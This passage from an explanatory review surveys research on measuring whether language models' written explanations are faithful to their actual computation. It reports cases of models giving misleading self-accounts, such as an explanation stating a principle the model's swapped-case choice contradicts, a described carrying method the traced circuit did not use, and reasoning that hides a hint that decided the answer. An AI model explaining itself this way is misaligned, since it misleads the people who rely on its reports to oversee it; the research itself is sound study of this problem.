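| Two models, one explanation for each possible label | 99.84% | 6.74 | 10.32 |
| Two models, explaining without a label | 93.87% | 0.55 | 3.76 |

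The simulator predicted the single model's labels almost perfectly when given the explanations written for those labels, but their LAS was only 4.34. The system that wrote an explanation for each possible label, much like NILE, scored about as well as people did. The worst system's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. On e-SNLI, all four systems' explanations overlapped with human wording to a similar degree, with BLEU scores between 19.4 and 20.9 out of 100. So explanations that are about equally close to human wording can differ greatly in how much they help a simulator, although BLEU measures shared phrases, not fluency.

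The adjustment can make the score less precise. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score. The 4.34 in the table has a margin of error of ±4.12 points, so the true value could be close to zero. The grouping also depends on what T5 can infer. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. Their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the correlation for the scores of individual items was only 0.29.

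### Checking the measures themselves

*FRAME* evaluates measures of this kind on a rationale that is just the label the classifier predicted, such as "contradiction". No text could be more consistent with the label, so a measure of consistency should give this rationale the top score.

Existing measures often failed this check. With pretrained simulators trained to predict the classifier's labels, the bare label raised accuracy on e-SNLI by only 9.1 points. With pretrained simulators trained on the correct labels, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. *FRAME* attributes these results to pretraining, which gives a simulator its own knowledge and obscures what the rationale contributed. With simulators that had no pretraining, the bare label raised accuracy by 54.8 points. The score from these simulators also differed by only 1.9 points depending on whether the classifier was right or wrong, compared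 with 33.0 points for the pretrained version trained on the same labels. But on CoS-E, the pretrained simulators trained on the correct labels were more sensitive to replacing the rationale with one that had a different meaning.

People's prior knowledge also affects the score. To suppress it, the researchers replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Five people learned to predict labels from the coded text. On 50 questions, seeing the bare label raised their accuracy by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 in plain English.

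Hase and colleagues try to discount the bare label, while *FRAME* gives it the highest score. The two approaches are compatible because *FRAME* uses the bare label for calibration, not as an example of a good explanation. Still, consistency guarantees little, since the highest-scoring rationale explains nothing. *FRAME* concludes that consistency alone cannot capture faithfulness.

It also points out that the simulator must be a different model from the classifier, because the classifier would always predict its own label correctly. Using a simulator's score to judge faithfulness therefore assumes that the two models reason alike.

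### Predicting the next case

The "sleeping" classifier's rationale passes a simulatability test on the item it was written for. A simulator that reads "A person cannot sleep while running" will correctly predict that the classifier outputs "contradiction". The rationale fails only when someone uses it to predict the classifier's label for a different item, such as the one about the child napping in a car seat.

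*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict its answers on related inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is precise, even though the answer about penguins is wrong.

GPT-4 said that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. That rationale implies that pork belly would be hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, GPT-4 said it wouldn't be.

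Language models wrote new questions that each explanation might help answer, and human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question. *Precision* is the share of implied answers that matched the explained model's answers. *Generality* measures how varied the questions with implied answers are. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork" does, but being more general didn't make explanations more precise.

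On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written after it. Chen and colleagues checked that the test could detect bad explanations by forcing the models to justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012). The raters agreed with one another much more closely (0.388), so noisy ratings don't account for the result. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models for human approval might not make their explanations more precise.

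These precision figures have no baseline, however. A reader who saw only the model's first answer might have predicted many of the others. A prediction can also fail because the model uses different facts from the reader. In one example, a model compares weights to decide that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can understand this method without knowing what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

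### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by measuring accuracy with and without the explanation and by taking most of their related inputs from real data.

Six of their datasets are public tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, incomes in 1994 and a bank's marketing campaign. The researchers turned each row into a short description followed by a yes-or-no question. In one example, the description is of a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure, and the question is whether he has heart disease. They paired each case with a neighbour from the same table that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of generated dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one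 of two groups. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

The tested model answered the first question of each pair and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw both questions and the answer, and guessed how the tested model would answer the second, neighbouring question. It then guessed again with the explanation. Because the predictor knew the first answer in both rounds, an explanation could not improve the guess just by revealing that answer.

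An improvement of ten points is harder to achieve from 85% than from 60%, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement. They call the result *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. A rise from 94% to 96% gives the same score. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative NSG.

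They tested 18 models from five families and averaged the results over five predictors. Each model's explanations helped on average, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows the smallest and largest model of most families. Developers have since released successors to its leading models, so it reflects late 2025 rather than the best current systems.

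| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
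| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

NSG depended on model size mainly among small models. It rose with each increase in size across the six Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B scored highest of all, ahead of two larger Gemma models. The commercial families showed no clear trend with size, and giving models more time to reason made little difference. These results only partly support Siegel and colleagues' finding that faithfulness rises with model size.

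The averages also hide failures on particular topics. NSG averaged 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where explanations from all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwens made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it, and between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition. The label is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have guessed right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

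In the clearest case, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to continue straight if the two groups were swapped. But when going straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

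The stated principle is clear and respectable, and it fits the first choice. As in the nursing example, the fault appears only when the two cases are compared. The pair doesn't prove that gender alone drove both choices, since a single answer to each version could vary by chance. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers questioned two of the open models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of that model's shortfall.

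In the income questions, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. The models apparently had more trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task, so hidden social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases.

### What a model knows about itself

An explanation can help the predictor without containing any inside knowledge of the classifier, since an explanation from a separate explainer might help just as much. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Wang asks for a similar comparison with a mere narrator.

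| Family of the tested model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predict its answers more than another model's explanation did, and the margins of error on the difference exclude zero. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the person had joined, while Claude's cited several factors, including low pay and a junior position. Five predictors then forecast GPT-5.2's new answer for a similar employee who had more education and had stayed longer. All five were right when given GPT-5.2's own explanation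 and wrong when given Claude's.

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. Some of the advantage could come from the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but the Gemma models had an advantage without any hidden reasoning.

The advantage is real but small. In each family, the other model's explanation delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of what NSG measures doesn't require access to the tested model's workings. An NSG of 35% therefore shouldn't be read as 35% self-knowledge. The few points of difference are better evidence of self-knowledge, but they could also have another source. Training may lead a model both to weigh recent hiring heavily and to write about it, even if its explanations don't draw on that weighting.

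### From predictive to faithful

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Their test relies on the converse, that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps with such predictions. This doesn't follow, because an explanation can correctly describe a model's general policy without describing the mechanism behind it.

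Suppose a model's rationale attributes its prediction of heart disease to the patient being over 60 and having chest pain during exercise. That rationale may predict the model's answers for similar patients very well. But the model might combine those two facts, or it might compare the whole description with typical patients from its training data, most of whom were older. Both mechanisms could give the same answers for all the neighbours in the test. The difference matters mainly for predicting the model's answer for an unusual patient, for whom the two mechanisms disagree. NSG for Qwen 3 32B did fall as the neighbours became less similar to the original case.

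A faithful rationale can also score low on these tests. Chen and colleagues note that a printout of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything. A low score may therefore mean that the simulator couldn't use the explanation.

The score also depends on the predictor. The main study used five language models as predictors, and without explanations they predicted a change too often. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to 12 to 20%. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting the predictors' bias, and an explanation that firmly defended the first answer might do this whatever its content. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. These gains correspond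 to NSG scores of roughly 23% and 34%, respectively.

Explanations may help people even less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models in the same study gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on their strength. The models could decline to guess, so some of that gain may come from declining less often. In one type of failure, a volunteer abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. Hong and Roth state that better prediction doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

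The tables make the classifier's answers unusually easy to explain in writing. Each case has at most about a dozen features, the question has two possible answers, and an explanation can do well by naming the features that matter and which answer each one favors. Much of the reasoning in a rationale such as "Child does not imply daughter" has no equivalent in these tables. Mayne and colleagues also tried ordinary written questions about social stereotypes. On these, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the main datasets. The change of subject may explain the drop as much as the change of format, since scores on Moral Machines were also low.

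The study has one comparison relevant to fluency. The Qwen models' explanations for users were more predictive than the raw reasoning that preceded them, although the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. But the prompt for the explanations asked for the important features, which may have been hard to find in the longer text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. It also can't show which text was closer to the model's computation, because a predictor sees the model's answers but not its computation.

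## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can change its computation partway between the input and the label, as well as compare its answers. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a new list of numbers, called an *activation*, and passes it to the next layer. If a researcher overwrites one activation and the label changes, that activation was part of the cause. The researcher can then compare this measured cause with the reason in the model's written rationale.

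In the example of the man running along the beach, a researcher could replace the activations at "running" with those from a premise about a man lying in bed. Doing this in the first layer is the same as editing the word. Doing it in later layers shows whether the classifier still uses the information at that position or has already moved it elsewhere. If the probability of "contradiction" doesn't change even when the activations are replaced in the first layer, the rationale "A person cannot sleep while running" is a false account of why the classifier chose that label.

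### Patching activations

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, applied a systematic version of this idea, *activation patching*, to written rationales. One of their e-SNLI items describes two girls in a room with blue curtains and asks whether the curtains can be inferred to be red. Changing "blue" to "red" in the premise should turn the answer from no to yes. The model processes the original text, then the edited text, then the edited text again with a single activation copied over from the original run. That activation belongs to one token in one layer. Its effect is:

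effect = p(original answer | edited text, one original activation) − p(original answer | edited text)

Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.10 on the edited text and 0.60 when the copied activation is in place. The effect is 0.50, so that activation carries much of the information behind the original answer. Yeo and colleagues measured this effect for every layer and every token from the edited word onwards. With 20 such tokens and 40 layers, one item takes 800 patched runs.

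The result is a grid of effects on the answer. After answering, the model had written an explanation, and they made a second grid by measuring how each activation affected the probability of the explanation's words. Their score, *causal faithfulness*, is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which compares the grids' patterns and ignores their overall size. With only two activations, effects of 0.5 and 0.1 on the answer and 0.05 and 0.01 on the explanation would score 1. If the effects on the explanation were 0.01 and 0.05 instead, the score would be 0.38.

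Yeo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models of three sizes on 100 items each from e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. Scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51 and tended to be higher for models that were larger, more accurate or instruction-tuned. On e-SNLI, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.26 before instruction tuning and 0.41 after it. But the prompts for the models without instruction tuning included three worked examples and the prompts for the others included none, which may account for some of the gap.

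One CoS-E question asks what kind of parents make the happiest child. Both versions of the largest model chose "loving couple". The version without instruction tuning wrote that birth, sex and adoption are all related to parents but that "loving couple best describes parents", and scored 0.70. The instruction-tuned version wrote that a loving couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, and scored 0.56. The clumsier rationale scored higher, but a single pair can't establish a pattern, and average scores are mostly higher for the models that write better.

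The score measures whether the same activations feed both outputs, regardless of what the explanation claims. It is similar to CC-SHAP and the gradient comparison by Wiegreffe and colleagues, but more detailed. The "sleeping" classifier could therefore score well on this measure too.

These related measures can also disagree sharply. For the smallest model without instruction tuning, CC-SHAP gave 0.82 on ComVE, while causal faithfulness was −0.06. Yeo and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to the strange inputs that CC-SHAP creates when it removes arbitrary combinations of words. Their method replaces words with sensible alternatives, but it needs annotations that mark which words to replace. They left out e-SNLI's neutral pairs for this reason, so the closest examination of a model's internals on this task omits the pairs that most need a written rationale.

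### Carrying the one

The clearest documented case of a model misdescribing its own computation involves arithmetic rather than classification. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used *circuit tracing*, which breaks activations down into features (recurring patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts) and follows how some features activate others.

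When the model added 36 and 59, its traced circuit had two main parts that worked in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got that answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

This is how schools teach addition, and the model has presumably read many similar explanations. The explanation is fluent, correct as a justification and useful to a child learning to add. It is also partly right about the circuit, which treated the final digits separately but didn't carry a one.

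None of the prediction tests would have caught this. Carrying and the traced method both give 95, and an observer who believed the explanation would correctly predict the model's answers to other simple sums. The edit tests wouldn't have helped much either, since an explanation of this type mentions every digit that affects the sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another method in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that they add by rotating from one point to another, a little like moving the hand of a clock. This makes it less likely that Claude is an exception, although we can't assume that different models add the same way, or even that different circuit analyses would find the same method.

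A traced circuit may not show how the model itself works. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that circuit tracing first builds a more readable substitute for the model and trains it to reproduce the model's behaviour. The circuit diagram describes this substitute. Two mechanisms that give the same outputs would pass as equally good substitutes, and prediction tests have the same weakness.

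Interventions on the original model reduce the problem. In another case from the same research, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the diagram showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that feature in the original model and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention would probably have failed if the diagram had been wrong about Texas. This check is strong but not fully independent, because the features still come from the substitute model.

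Anthropic says the method sheds light on only "a part of what happens" inside the model. Its researchers also chose the cases, simple tasks meant to represent ten important kinds of behaviour, and each diagram takes a lot of human work. The addition case therefore shows that a sensible explanation can misdescribe a computation, but not how often this happens, especially in classifiers that label film reviews or pairs of sentences.

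### Testing the tests on models with known reasons

Researchers could check tests of faithfulness by giving a model a reason they chose and seeing whether the tests detect it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried this by editing facts in a model. In one version Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is equally fluent for both versions but faithful only to the first.

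A good test should score the faithful explanation in each pair higher than the other. The share of pairs on which it does so is its *diagnosticity*. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced this measure for attributions. A test that scored explanations at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.50.

Zaman and Srivastava used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks. Several of the tests treat the explanation as a chain of thought. They cut it short, replace it with dots or add a mistake, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Another test paraphrases the explanation, which should not change the answer. The table shows diagnosticity for fact-checking and for counting the objects in a list that belong to a category.

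| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Add a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

On the same task, the test that replaces the text with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% of the time for Gemma. Someone who had validated the test only on Qwen would have been badly misled about Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, scoring above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task, but it was significantly better than chance in only five. No test was significantly better than chance on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

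Simulatability and the word-insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues did far worse, with scores between 0 and 0.077. These low scores partly reflect how diagnosticity treats ties. Both tests give coarse scores, so the two explanations in a pair will often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. A test that tied on 99 pairs out of 100 and ranked the last one correctly would score 0.01 without ever scoring the wrong explanation higher. The word-insertion test was also unlikely to separate the pairs because Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations in advance, so neither was likely to mention a word inserted at random. The low scores do show that these tests can rarely separate two explanations of a single answer, but averages over thousands of edits, such as those of Siegel and colleagues, may still be informative.

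The model's supposedly known reasons are not completely certain either. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the altered facts in the prompt rather than editing the weights, and a model may ignore such facts. They checked for this by measuring which explanation's text the edited model predicted better. It was almost always the faithful one for the fact-checking task, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between cities and countries, probably because the capitals the model had learned in training outweighed the altered facts. The highest score in the study, 0.939 for CC-SHAP, comes from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret. When they edited the weights instead, the scores were generally lower but followed a similar pattern.

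### Tests on the prompt and tests on the parameters

Tests that damage an explanation or edit an input work on text, and researchers call what these tests measure *contextual faithfulness*. *Parametric faithfulness* concerns what the model has stored in its weights. To measure it, researchers train the model to forget the knowledge in one step of its written reasoning. If the model's answer then changes, the step counts as faithful.

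Both kinds of test mostly concern chains of thought, which come before the answer, so the tests apply less directly to a rationale that a classifier writes after its label.

Zaman and Srivastava compared these tests on the same texts in a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and looked at cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. For the three smaller models, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of those cases. Such reasoning is unfaithful by the usual standard.

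Other tests often gave different results. For Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the unfaithful reasoning with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases, and the forgetting test found a faithful step in at least half of the cases it could assess. Gemma 3 4B scored higher on the dots test and lower on the forgetting test. The forgetting test is lenient because a chain passes if even one step is influential. It also uses the answer the model gives without its written reasoning, so it applies only where that answer matches the one given with the reasoning.

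Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the hint acted through the text that failed to mention it. They kept the original question, without the hint, and swapped in the reasoning that the model had written with the hint:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | original question, hinted reasoning) − p(hinted answer | original question, original reasoning)

With the professor's hint, this was reliably above zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets, so the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence to the answer. They conclude that much of what researchers call unfaithful is merely incomplete, since a short text can't mention everything.

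We think this is right as a warning against relying on hints alone, but a text can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so a program must write down the first five before it can compute 42. But "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the program computed 42. The program could even add 10 to each number when writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would work just as well, but a reader would misunderstand every number.

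A model may likewise use its written reasoning to store intermediate results, with the text encoding something different from what we read in it. Pipelines and the Trojan explanations described by Jacovi and Goldberg have the same problem. Whether or not we call it unfaithful, an incomplete explanation fails someone who needs to know that a professor's opinion decided the answer.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to do better on one faithfulness test, then checked the models' results on the other tests. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them, and trained the model either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst. The study, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, is also a chapter of Sun's thesis.

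The two kinds of faithfulness mostly improved together. Training on a contextual test improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the parametric test improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). These rates are weak support for Sun and colleagues' view that the parametric test is the more reliable target, because they hardly differ and the second leaves out one model that had responded badly to training on one dataset. The size of the gains supports their view better. Training on the dots test recovered about 80% of the parametric improvement that direct training gave, but training on the test that cuts reasoning short recovered only 23% on one of the datasets. All the gains were small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the training method, on scales that run from 0 or −1 to 1.

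The clearest conflict was between two contextual tests. When Sun and colleagues trained models to react to an inserted mistake, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense, because a model does well on the mistake test if its answer changes with the text, and on the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same. An ideal model would react only to changes in meaning, but training on one test alone won't necessarily produce one.

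In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for a good strategy to improve health. Before training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that a spa might not do much for general health. After training, it again chose the spa trip and wrote that rest is good for health. The new text is more coherent, and most readers would find it more convincing, but we can't tell from the text whether it is also truer. The study didn't measure fluency, but nothing in these results suggests that models had to write worse to score higher on faithfulness.

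### Models that describe their own activations

Ordinary training rewards a rationale for resembling human text, but researchers who can measure a model's internal causes could instead reward the rationale for describing those causes correctly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models to describe, among other things, what their internal features respond to and how patching an activation would change their output. The correct descriptions came from measurements on the model, so the loss depended on the model's computation, unlike the loss for e-SNLI. These descriptions are about features and interventions, so turning them into a reason that a moderator could read would take another step.

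*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, don't need any measured causes. As Šekrst and Geld describe them, each consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and describes it in a few fragments of English. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close to the original. The usual score is:

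variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reproductions) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the average activation. The scores for three Claude models were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

This design shows unusually clearly how fluency can conflict with information about the activation. The reward for accurate reproduction doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, which might well work better than English. The developers therefore begin by training the first copy on summaries written by Claude, then penalise it for moving too far from that style. This penalty competes with the reward for accurate reproduction.

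For some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model took an English-speaking user to be Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated it. This led the developers to faulty training data in which they had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, the description mentioned "rabbit" when the model was about to complete a rhyme. The developers changed the word to "mouse", turned both descriptions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

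Šekrst and Geld argue that such descriptions identify an activation without explaining it. In their hypothetical example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the right activation, in which case the reproduction would be just as good even if the claim about softening bad news were false. The score therefore tests whether a description points to the right state, but not whether it is correct about what that state does.

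The developers' own results support this. They deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reproductions became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims did more damage when they were on a related subject than on an unrelated one. We would expect that second difference if the score rewards closeness, but not if it rewards truth. The share of invented details also stayed flat during training. The developers don't claim otherwise, and they advise people to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

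Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where people need it most. If a model has a hidden goal, there may be no other way to confirm a description of it. We find this persuasive for hidden goals but less worrying for classifiers, whose labels are visible. Suppose an autoencoder describes an activation in the beach example as "the hypothesis mentions sleeping, and the model is comparing this with the running". Šekrst and Geld suggest a check similar to the one with the rhyme, in which a researcher would change "running" to "lying in bed" in the description, turn both versions back into activations and add the difference to the classifier's own activation. If the reproduced activation hardly changes, the score never supported the claim about comparing. If it does change but the label stays at "contradiction", the classifier probably wasn't making the comparison.

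## Studies that measure faithfulness and plausibility together

A study can show a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility only by measuring both. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, warned that making a language model's explanations more plausible might make them less faithful. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, objected that such work had mostly discussed the problem without measuring it.

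"Trade-off" can mean two things here. Developers choosing a prompt or a training method need to know whether there is a *within-model* trade-off, where making one model's rationales more plausible makes them less faithful. Someone choosing between finished models needs to know whether there is a *between-model* trade-off, where models with more plausible rationales tend to have less faithful ones.

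These invented scores show how the two can come apart.

| Model and prompt | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, plain prompt | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Small model, told to be convincing | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Large model, plain prompt | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Large model, told to be convincing | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Telling either model to be convincing lowers its faithfulness score by 0.10. The large model still scores higher than the small one on both faithfulness and plausibility, whichever prompts we compare, perhaps because it has better reasons and writes better. A study that compared only the two models would therefore find no trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, and a developer who relied on it would wrongly assume that the prompt doesn't reduce faithfulness.

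### Explaining a decision in English

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues report a within-model trade-off in *Lost in Interpretation*. They consider companies that receive messages in many languages but want explanations in English. In their example, a bank customer writes in Hindi that money has left an account but has not arrived. The model sometimes summarises this in English as a failed transaction, which omits that the money is missing.

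The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on e-SNLI, FEVER (checking claims against a text) and HateXplain (detecting hate speech). A translation model put the items into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. For each item, the prompt asked for a label, one to three passages copied exactly from the input, and an explanation of one to three sentences. The explanation had to be in the input's language in one condition and in English in the other. The copied passages stayed in the input's language in both conditions so that the researchers could mask them. Two models, three tasks and four languages gave 24 comparisons.

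Comprehensiveness here is the share of items whose label changes when the cited passages are masked. Sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when everything else is masked. To approximate plausibility, Banerjee and colleagues used *span agreement*, the overlap between the words the model cited and those in the human rationale:

span agreement = 2 × shared words / (words the model cited + words in the human rationale)

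If the model cites three words, the human rationale marks five, and two words appear in both, the score is 4 / 8 = 0.50. For e-SNLI, whose human rationales are sentences, only the words that also occur in the input are counted.

Asking for English lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in 19. Label accuracy never changed by more than 0.01. With Qwen on Hindi e-SNLI, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 while span agreement rose from 0.417 to 0.467. On Hindi FEVER, Qwen's comprehensiveness fell from 0.579 to 0.101. The wording of the prompt doesn't explain this. Across five paraphrases, comprehensiveness on Hindi e-SNLI had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, compared with the drop of 0.258.

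Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations are often fluent but only loosely connected to the classifier's decision. They advise auditors to check explanations written in the language of the input and to treat English ones as summaries.

### Did the explanations become more plausible?

The drop in comprehensiveness is consistent, but a trade-off also requires a gain in plausibility. This table averages the eight comparisons for each task.

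| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement | Comparisons where span agreement rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 6 of 8 |
| FEVER | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 6 of 8 |
| HateXplain | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 4 of 8 |

Span agreement rose in only 16 of the 24 comparisons. Comprehensiveness fell most on FEVER, where span agreement hardly changed. Across all 24 comparisons, the changes in the two measures are almost uncorrelated (about 0.04). If there were a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, we might expect comprehensiveness to fall furthest where span agreement rose most.

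Banerjee and colleagues report that, for hate speech, faithfulness and plausibility often both get worse when the explanation is in English, because English explanations lose slang and cultural references. They treat this as a separate failure, not a trade-off. In one Chinese example, Llama's Chinese explanation cited the slur, but its English explanation omitted it.

Span agreement is also only a proxy for plausibility. It is a reasonable one, since it correlated at 0.67 with bilingual raters' judgments of how convincing 100 explanations per condition were. But the paper doesn't report whether the raters found the English explanations more convincing on average, which would have been a more direct test. The paper also doesn't measure fluency.

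The paper's main example of a "deceptive" explanation doesn't show a trade-off either. The premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house, and the hypothesis is that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it cited "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking both changed the label from entailment to neutral. When it explained in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that left the label unchanged, so the cited evidence was not necessary for the label. The English explanation is fluent, but its span agreement was 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the Hindi one, so it was worse on both faithfulness and plausibility by the study's own measures.

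### Why did sufficiency rise?

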